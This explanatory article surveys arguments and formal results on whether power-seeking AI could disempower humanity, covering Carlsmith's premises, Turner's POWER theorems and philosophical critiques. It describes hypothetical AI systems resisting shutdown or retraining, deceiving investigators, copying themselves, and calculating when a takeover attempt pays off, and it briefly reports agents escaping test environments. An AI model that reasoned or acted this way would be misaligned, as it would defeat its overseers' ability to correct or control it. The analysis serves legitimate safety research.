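# Could AI systems that seek power disempower humanity?

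## What it would mean for an AI system to seek power over people

One of the most debated dangers of advanced artificial intelligence is that AI systems could take control away from people. This could happen even if the systems hate no one, because money, computers, allies and freedom from interference help with nearly any project. A system that plans well towards a goal its makers did not quite intend may therefore do better by acquiring these things and keeping them from anyone who could switch it off.

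Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 gave early versions of this argument. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, splits it into six premises and gives a probability for each. Readers who disagree with the conclusion can then see which premises they doubt.

### Power, agents and goals

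Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps a wide range of agents pursue a wide range of goals in a given environment. Examples include money, computing resources, influence and freedom of action. An agent is a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards goals. Someone who wants to be in New York on Friday buys a plane ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. The ticket is an instrumental goal, something a person seeks because it helps to reach another goal. Unlike a plane ticket, power helps with almost any goal, a claim that Alexander Turner and others have put into mathematical form.

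Carlsmith counts a system as an agent if its workings are close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. A thermostat does not qualify, because it keeps a room warm without planning anything. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model an agent either, unless it chose that output because the output advances some goal. Saying that a system "seeks" power is therefore a prediction about its behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point with an AI system that manages a company's supply chain, for which gathering resources and keeping options open would simply be good ways of doing the job.

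A system is misaligned if it is disposed to act on goals, or in ways, that its developers did not intend. Carlsmith does not count a trading program as misaligned if it loses money because it misjudged a share price, since it failed at a goal its developers did intend. He compares that kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, which even someone very good at the job might do.

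Most misaligned behaviour would also not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People could be badly hurt. But the system does not break into other computers to get better at directing electricity to that town, and it does not resist engineers who try to disconnect it from the grid. If it did either, it would be power-seeking, meaning that it would be acting to gain or keep power in ways its developers and users did not intend.

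Carlsmith considers that distinction important because of what happens after a failure. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it. It might hide, copy itself or mislead investigators, and it would adjust as they changed their methods. Contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they spread by copying themselves, though they do not plan. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how such a failure would grow to threaten everyone before somebody noticed and stopped it.

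### The systems that concern Carlsmith

Three properties mark out the systems in Carlsmith's argument.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. It need not be better at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.
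- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans towards goals on the basis of a model of the world, as the traveller to New York does. Its goals need not be simple, permanent or written down anywhere in its code.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what gaining and keeping power over people would bring about. As a rough test, such a system could work out about as well as a human what would follow if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answer in its plans.

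AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, shows that a system can have some of these properties without the others. It plans, and it plays Go better than any human, but it models only the game, so it has no way to represent its power supply or the people who could turn it off.

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or some of each. Systems have improved a lot since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The strongest agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,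 2026). Agents do worse when their work can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The "week" measures how hard a task is for a human expert, not how long an agent can run unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The weakness in judgment matters too, because much of what it would take to gain power over people, such as choosing whom to trust or guessing how a government will react, has no known correct answer to check against.

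### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070. He gave his own probability for each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
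| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
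| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In the fifth premise, disempowerment means that nearly everyone permanently loses control over the course of society. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is a question about values as much as about AI.

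The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, which comes to about 0.051, or 5%.

Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the second premise mostly reflects the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, because collections of specialised tools can do the same work. Although he is worried about the risk, he gave the third premise only 40%. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but developers may only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would go a long way towards that. He put the fourth premise at 65% rather than higher partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and put people on guard, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

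People who agree on the other five premises can still reach very different totals if they disagree about the fifth, that power-seeking would scale to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. The probabilities of the other five multiply to about 12.8%, so the total is 12.8% times a reader's credence in the fifth. A credence of 5% gives a total of 0.6%, 20% gives 2.6%, and 80% gives 10.3%. Even certainty about the fifth gives only 12.8%, because the other premises remain in doubt, especially the third.

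In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to above 10%. To reach 10% by changing only the fifth premise, he would need to give it a credence of about 78%. Treating the first two premises as settled, which looks much more reasonable in late 2026 than it did in 2021, gives 9.9% with the other four unchanged.

Carlsmith did not offer these figures as measurements, and none of them deserves much trust as one. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. The method also has known biases. People hesitate to assign a probability as high as 98%, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. They also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and so may rate the later ones too low. The product also leaves out catastrophes that power-seeking systems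 could cause by a route that breaks one of the premises, for which he would have added a percentage point or two.

Another worry is that several premises rely on the same claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, notes that the leading arguments for both the third and the fourth premise appeal to the claim that misaligned systems would tend to seek power, which the paper disputes. If that claim is false, both premises lose their main support.

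### Seeking power and getting it

The fifth premise goes further than the fourth because it requires AI systems to succeed in disempowering humanity, not just to try. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, would be a historic disaster but would still leave governments, armies and courts under human control.

How far an attempt gets depends on the system's abilities and the defences against it. Carlsmith's examples range from an easy case, in which a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, to a hard one, in which a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. He warns against assuming that a system "better than any human" is "able to do anything". A system could outperform every individual expert and still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including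 AI systems that do what the organisation wants. A system seeking power in 2040, say, would face the defences of that time rather than those of 2021.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, applies this point to the events of the past year. AI agents have escaped from test environments, hacked companies and probed government websites, and Steckler thinks these incidents warrant serious concern. He doubts that they lead to AI systems overthrowing governments by military force, because seizing hard power is so much harder than anything the agents did. These views are consistent. The incidents are evidence that agents will do things nobody asked for and can beat some of today's defences, which bears on the fourth premise. They are much weaker evidence about the fifth, where the obstacles are of a different kind. It would also be a mistake to take too much reassurance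 from an attempt that people contained, since it shows only that those defences held against that system, and the next system may be more capable.

### One system or many

Popular accounts of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize enough power to disempower humanity, usually feature a single machine that surpasses all its rivals. Such a takeover would require a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability or resources large enough to overcome all opposition. Many people reject the whole argument for takeover risk because they find such a lead implausible.

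Carlsmith's argument does not require a single AI system to dominate. He is concerned with whether humans end up without power, regardless of who holds it. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to them even though no single person or institution rules the world and people constantly compete with each other. In the same way, many AI systems of similar strength could compete and bargain among themselves while people no longer had enough power to take part. Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous" once nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and those systems drive most scientific, technological and economic growth.

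If there are many AI systems, rivals might obstruct each other, or some might side with people. But they could also cooperate against human opposition even where their goals differ, and copies of one system may coordinate better than any human group. If the same flawed training method produced most of them, shutting down one would not solve the problem.

### People who use AI to seize power

AI could also help people take power from other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. In an accompanying post, Davidson and colleagues compare such a coup with a takeover by AI itself. Both begin with humanity developing superhuman AI. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup it seizes power for the small group that controls it.

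An AI takeover and a coup by people who control AI systems can look alike from the outside, and many of the same abilities would be useful for either, but the remedies differ. Better alignment makes a takeover less likely, but it does nothing by itself to prevent a coup, since the AI system in a coup does what its controllers intend. For coups, Davidson and colleagues worry about AI workforces loyal only to the head of an institution, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A system with a secret loyalty is close to the border between the two threats, because to everyone except the person it serves, it would behave much like a misaligned one.

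Estimates for the two threats can't simply be added or ranked, because they assume different things about alignment. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the forum author nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, mostly by routes that involve a head of government. That figure rests on gut estimates and a simple model, and it assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) arrives this century and that developers have solved alignment. Carlsmith's 5% concerns futures in which developers have not solved it.

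## Why power helps with almost any goal, and what the proofs leave open

Carlsmith's argument relies on the claim that power helps with almost any goal. Omohundro's 2008 version of this claim uses the example of a chess-playing robot designed only to win games. The robot can't win if it is switched off, and it can search further ahead if it has more computers. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, it would resist shutdown, break into other machines, copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes his description of these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

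Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in 2012 and developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called it instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) would converge on the same instrumental goals. He listed five: an agent would try to survive, protect its present goals from change, improve its own thinking, develop better technology and acquire resources. It would protect its present goals because a later version of itself with other goals would stop working towards them. Bostrom did not list power, but Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most or all of these goals are ways of having more power.

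Bostrom combined this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't infer that a system will care about people from the fact that it is intelligent, but we can still guess some of the steps it will take toward whatever goal it has.

People generally agree that survival and resources would help with most goals, but disagree about whether agents are therefore likely to pursue them and how far they would go to secure them.

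### States, rewards and POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove that power helps with almost any goal. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In this model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves the world to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number.

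Rewards that come later count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. As γ approaches 1, the agent values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the largest expected total of discounted reward. Turner and colleagues used optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

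They then defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, taking the average over many possible reward functions. They write it in capitals to separate it from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the total reward an optimal policy would earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into something like a reward per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

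### Shutdown or three other outcomes

A small example shows where the result comes from. An agent can take one of two paths. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a junction where the agent can choose between three other final states, A, B and C. The agent can never leave a final state once it enters it. Suppose the agent is patient enough that only the final state matters, and that the four final states, including shutdown, have different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0.

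There are 24 ways to assign those rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. So continuing is the best choice for three quarters of the possible goals, even though nobody put a wish to survive into any of them.

Turner and colleagues prove much more general results by swapping rewards in this way. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of A, B or C makes continuing best. Each goal that favours shutdown can therefore be turned into three goals that favour continuing, and no two goals that favour shutdown produce the same one. This depends only on the order of the rewards, not on their sizes.

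The POWER of each path does depend on the sizes. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state gets whatever reward that state happens to have, which averages 0.5. An agent at the junction takes the best of three, which averages 0.75. With n final states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1). Ten states give about 0.91 and a hundred give about 0.99, so in this model the first few options matter far more than the rest. (POWER at the junction equals the three-quarters share of goals only because the rewards are evenly spread. With some other spread, POWER would change and the share would not.)

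Turner and colleagues extended this to any environment in which the options along one path include a copy of the options along another, once the states are relabelled. The path with more options then tends to have more POWER and to be optimal. Here "tends" means that, for every reward function, the claim holds for at least as many of its relabellings as it fails for. They also showed that optimal policies for perfectly patient agents tend to avoid ending up in any one final state if they can reach others. Shutdown is usually a single final state in such models, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the game's real score.

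The paper's results cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, whereas real tasks involve hidden information and real systems are rarely optimal. Irregular randomness can break the symmetry that the proofs rely on. In some environments, seeking POWER is even a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a path that is slightly worse for most goals but enormously better for a few can have the higher POWER. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents gather resources at other agents' expense.

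### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. A procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Turner and Tadepalli's first example is a Pac-Man game with three possible endings, in which a ghost kills him, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. If the endings are assigned the values 10, 5 and 0, and he always goes for the highest, then death is best in two of the six possible arrangements and fruit in four. Survival can also be more common when he isn't maximising anything. They consider a rule that takes a number from one to six and sends him into the ghost only when the number is one, so he survives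 for five of the six settings. A rule that sends him into the ghost whatever the setting is not retargetable, and their theorem does not apply to it.

The theorem quantifies the tendency. If every setting that leads to outcome set X has n different rearrangements that lead to set Y, and none of these overlap, then at least n times as many settings lead to Y as to X. In the opening position of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, a player can press down or take one of four other actions. For an agent that takes whichever first action has the highest reward, at least four times as many settings lead to one of those four actions as to pressing down. In a post on his website, TurnTrout, Turner lists other procedures that the theorem covers, including "satisficers", which settle for a plan that is good enough.

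Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers so many procedures that it includes some that don't pursue a goal. In one of their examples, an agent ignores its goal and picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random. It survives two times out of three, so by their definition it tends to seek power, even though nothing in its workings represents power, the ghost or anything else. The theorem concerns how many settings lead to a given outcome, so a designer who chooses settings carefully could always pick from the minority that don't lead to power-seeking.

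### What the proofs leave open about trained systems

Turner and Tadepalli's argument about real AI is therefore more speculative than their theorem. They treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the system it produces. They expect training methods to become more retargetable as they become more useful, since a method that can produce a good coder, lawyer or chemist can be pointed at many targets. If most of those targets reward keeping options open, most of the resulting systems would keep their options open. This seems plausible, but the proof does not establish it, and nobody has shown that the goals companies train for are representative of all possible goals.

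According to a footnote in the paper, a capable system also does not necessarily pursue the reward used to train it. Reward changes the network during training and so shapes how it behaves in new situations, but that is not the same as giving it the aim of collecting reward. A proof about most reward functions therefore does not automatically apply to most trained systems. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to narrow the gap between reward functions and trained systems in 2023. As Clark summarises their result, an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown when it meets a new situation. This result is also mathematical rather than experimental, and it assumes that the agent learns a goal.

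Turner has become more cautious about the first paper. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022), he still concluded that since most agent goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". But he had already told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from advanced AI. Later, on TurnTrout, he called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment. He prefers the paper with Tadepalli because it might at least apply to realistic agents and how people train them.

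### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Philosophers have mostly disputed the inference that an AI system would seek power because power would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to build up its resources first, because that would delay the milk.

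Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, divides the thesis into three claims of increasing strength: certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, many agents are likely to pursue those things, and many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. Carlsmith's conclusion needs the strongest claim, and Thorstad finds that the theorems at most support weaker ones.

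The distinction is sound, but it offers less reassurance than it may seem to.

Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of the other things he values. Whether an AI system would hold back also depends on what else it values. Carlsmith's third premise concerns whether developers can reliably train such values into a system.

The drawbacks that put Gallow off becoming a billionaire may also be smaller for an AI system. A mathematician who spends ten years getting rich loses ten years of mathematics, while a system that can run copies of itself could do both at once. Gallow anticipates this kind of reply and argues that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says a superintelligent agent's drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about its desires. That is a fair answer to a general claim about all possible minds, but it is weaker when the drawback is simply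 time or computing power taken from the agent's main task. That loss would hinder nearly any goal, and greater ability does reduce it.

### If the goals were random

Gallow also tested the thesis by calculating which choices would be rational for Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. His descriptions of the possible futures include Sia's own choice, so Sia can like or dislike an action for its own sake.

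In a single decision between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer leaving people alone as to prefer seizing their resources. With three actions available, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, and with four, at least 12.5%.

This is consistent with the three-quarters result, although the two seem to conflict. If a lottery, rather than the agent, picks between A, B and C at the fork, the agent has to compare the reward of shutdown with the average of the other three rewards. By Gallow's result, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, continuing is better exactly half the time. Surviving has no extra value in this version, because its advantage in the original example came entirely from the agent being able to choose later.

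Gallow does find that advantage in sequences of decisions. Sia's choices lean towards actions that allow more choices later, keep its present desires, and leave less to chance. The biases are modest, and in one illustration with three actions, Sia's chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, technology or resources as such, and notes that keeping a new and disruptive agent alive might leave more to chance than ending its life. Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is open to dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

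Clark replies that the case for avoiding shutdown does not depend on goals being random. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down before it finishes makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. This form of the argument is stronger when applied to the systems companies are building, since people want agents that can carry out long tasks.

 

Clark qualifies the argument by noting that an agent unsure whether it has the right goal may welcome human correction, because correction would help it. Clark also notes that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its strength, so it cannot by itself predict what an agent will do.

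### Counting outcomes

The proofs rely on counting goals, and Thorstad argues that such counts are easy to manipulate. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states where an agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most goals favour going there.

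For example, if Dreamland at the fork had ten final states and A, B and C stayed the same, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland for 10 out of every 13 goals, or 77%. Continuing would be best for only 23%, even though nothing about the agent or the outside world had changed.

A defender could say that a sensible agent would see ten ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad agrees, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want. The best reply is to stop counting states and consider which differences between outcomes matter to the goals people actually give AI systems. Those goals are about software, money, medicines and customers, all of which an agent can affect while it is still running but not from Dreamland. This reply preserves much of the original intuition, but it makes the argument depend on facts about training, which the theorems leave out.

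Thorstad also objects to judging how likely a goal is by swapping the values assigned to different outcomes. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make this person a robber, but that doesn't show they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates many more swaps that favour a life of crime, without making such a life more likely. In the same way, the number of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is little evidence of how likely careful developers are to produce one of them.

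Turner and colleagues accept part of this, since they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That is a claim about how difficult alignment is, which the swapping argument cannot settle. Still, Thorstad's comparison holds only if AI training works about as well as a decent upbringing, and that also needs evidence.

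Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, once imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on moral grounds. He argues that it makes little sense to treat future systems as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't. But a model's good answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act in the middle of a long task, since the agents that broke into companies over the past year could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

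### Power over what?

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, think that the debate conflates different meanings of "power". One is control over resources that matter to people, including control over other people's decisions, which a president has a great deal of. Another is being able to achieve a particular goal even when things go wrong, as when a traveller carries enough money for a taxi in case the bus to the airport breaks down. A third is usefulness across a wide range of goals, which is close to what Turner and colleagues measure and helps outsiders make predictions about an agent whose goals they do not know.

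Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents to seek the traveller's kind of power, because any sensible plan for a distant goal allows for surprises. Whether this leads to control over people depends on the goal and on the agent's abilities. Money helps with many goals but is not much use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and being president would get in the way of a career in professional baseball. An AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π might seize every chip factory, or it might decide that its calculations are safer in a healthy human economy that keeps making and improving chips.

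They end up agnostic and estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. The estimate is a personal judgment and was not calculated from a model.

The strongest reply to Levinstein and Rushing uses their own definition. A plan that allows for surprises has to allow for the people who can stop it. If they are the most likely cause of failure, making the plan robust means reducing their ability to interfere. Levinstein and Rushing accept that an agent might choose takeover if it saw people, or a rival AI that people might build, as a real threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a material that people also need. But an agent can also make interference less likely by being useful and doing what people ask.

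### When power can rank an agent's options

Tarsney wanted a version of the thesis that assumes less about the agent's goals and surroundings than Turner's theorems do. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each plan it could follow results in a set of probabilities over the outcomes, which he calls a lottery. A position gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. Tarsney then asks what the agent would choose if it maximised expected utility and its utilities were random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences ruled out.

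"Wider" can mean several things, and he proves a different result for each.

| Sense of "wider" | Position P gives more power than Q if | How often a random agent picks P over Q |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | P offers every lottery that Q offers, and others too | More than half the time |
| Interiority | P extends Q's range of lotteries in every direction | Always (probability 1) |
| Inclusion after relabelling | P includes Q's range once some outcomes trade places | At least half the time |
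| Interiority after relabelling | P extends Q's range in every direction once some outcomes trade places | More than half the time |

Survival usually counts as more power by inclusion, because a living agent can get whatever it would have got by dying if it does nothing. Free information also counts, since an agent can always ignore it. Extra money or computing power may come close to interiority if it helps with everything, though Tarsney admits that this is quite idealised.

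Gallow objects that results like these are close to true by definition, and that power with no downside is worth having only in the sense that birthday candles with no downside are. Tarsney replies that his results also apply when power has a downside. If a position extends an agent's range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk of something bad to reach it.

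Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others a chance of 1/3. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a chance of 1/2, leaving each of the others 1/6.

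Suppose an agent is easy to please, with utility 0 for one terrible outcome and 1 for the rest. It gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the terrible outcome, but only 5/6 by boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 by ruling out another outcome and 1/2 by boosting its favourite. The two agents make opposite choices, so no ranking of the two positions by power can predict both. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing something about its goals.

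The problem largely disappears for agents with a chance of near-total power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could get whatever it most wanted, so no expected-utility maximiser would rank another position higher. Near-total power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict most about AI systems that have a good chance of such a position, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for near-total power and pursuing it is risky, the thesis may predict rather little.

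Tarsney does not settle how large the effect is. He says the most interesting thing to calculate would be how likely an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. He also assumes that agents care only about outcomes, though some might dislike seeking power in itself. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to have this dislike than to like seeking power in itself, but developers can try to train agents to have it.

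More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. In his sense, each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, because then one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

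## When a planning system would try to take power

An agent that would benefit from more power may still be better off not trying to get it, because the attempt could fail and the agent would then lose whatever it was gaining by cooperating. Tarsney left open how often an agent with random goals would take that risk. If we know or guess an agent's values, we can calculate in a few lines whether the risk is worth taking.

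### How likely success has to be

Suppose an AI system can either go on cooperating with people or try to take power. Let s be the value it places on a successful attempt, f the value it places on a failed one, and c the value it places on cooperating. If it thinks the attempt has a probability p of success, the expected value of trying is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

The attempt pays when this is greater than c. If the system prefers success to failure, that happens when

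p > (c − f)/(s − f)

The fraction on the right is a threshold. It measures how far up the scale from failure to success the system places cooperation.

Suppose a system values success at s = 1, failure at f = 0 and cooperation at c = 0.6. Trying to take power is then better than cooperating only if the chance of success is above 60%. If failure is much worse, say f = −1, the threshold rises to 1.6/2, or 80%. Now suppose f is 0 again, but developers are about to retrain the system to pursue other goals. Cooperating would do little for its current goals, so c might be only 0.1, and a chance of just over 10% would be enough.

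The threat of retraining may also change f. Developers would probably retrain a system they caught trying to take power, but they were going to retrain it anyway. If failure leaves the system no worse off than cooperation, c − f is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. A penalty would raise the threshold again (c = 0.1 and f = −1 give 55%), but it isn't obvious what penalty developers could threaten that such a system would consider worse than losing its goals.

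The p in the formula is the system's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. The value of cooperating also includes anything the system expects to gain by waiting, such as a better chance of taking power later. A system that behaves well now may therefore still be planning to take power later.

### What the system cares about

Carlsmith examined this choice in more detail in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He thought that people, including himself in earlier work, had too often pointed to an incentive to seek power without asking whether it outweighed everything else the system cared about. He splits the value of success into how much the system wants the power, which he calls ambition, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, which he calls inhibition.

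His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but even if she succeeded, she would have to leave her normal life and go on the run. At those odds, stealing is worthwhile only if she values her present life less than the midpoint between the values she places on success and failure. Someone who likes her job, dislikes lying and dreads prison would value her present life far above that midpoint.

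A system also has less reason to try to take power when doing so would take a long time. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computing power useful, but it may not have time to break into other computers to get it. Or suppose that taking power needs five years and a system values a result 10% less for each year of delay. A success worth 1 when it arrives is then worth only about 0.59 today. If cooperating is worth 0.6 today, the system should cooperate even if it is certain that an attempt to take power would succeed.

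Carlsmith doubts that companies need systems that plan over unlimited periods, though some jobs, such as helping a business grow over five years, require planning fairly far ahead. A system could also develop a longer planning horizon by accident. For example, developers might train a system to avoid harm and end up with one that tries to minimise harm in the distant future.

A system's attitude to risk can greatly change the threshold. Suppose cooperation would give a system lasting control of 4% of the world's resources, success would give it everything, and failure would leave it with nothing. If doubling its resources always doubles their value to the system, it needs only a 4% chance of success. If their value grows with the square root of the amount, so that each gain matters less than the one before, it needs a 20% chance. If it has no use for more than 5% of the world's resources,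 cooperation would give it four fifths of what it can use, so it needs an 80% chance.

Modest goals therefore help a lot, but they aren't a guarantee. If the last of these systems thinks there is an even chance that people will take its 4% away, the value of cooperating halves and the threshold drops to 40%. A forum discussion, *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, raises the further problem that a "lazy" AI system might build a tireless one to do its work.

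Inhibition can make an attempt unattractive even to an ambitious system. With s = 1, f = 0 and c = 0.6, as before, the threshold is a 60% chance of success. If the system subtracts 0.3 from the value of an attempt, whether or not it works, because of the lying and stealing involved, the threshold rises to 90%. If it subtracts 0.4 or more, no chance of success is high enough. But inhibitions apply to particular means, so a system that refuses to lie may still accept a plan that requires no lying, and a very capable system would have more plans to choose from.

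### Easy and non-easy power-seeking

Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" if an attempt would be highly likely to succeed, and "non-easy" if it would have a real but not high chance of success. People often blur the two by asking what an AI system "could" do. Most people could rob their local pharmacy, in the sense that they might get away with it, but the risk of getting caught still affects whether they try.

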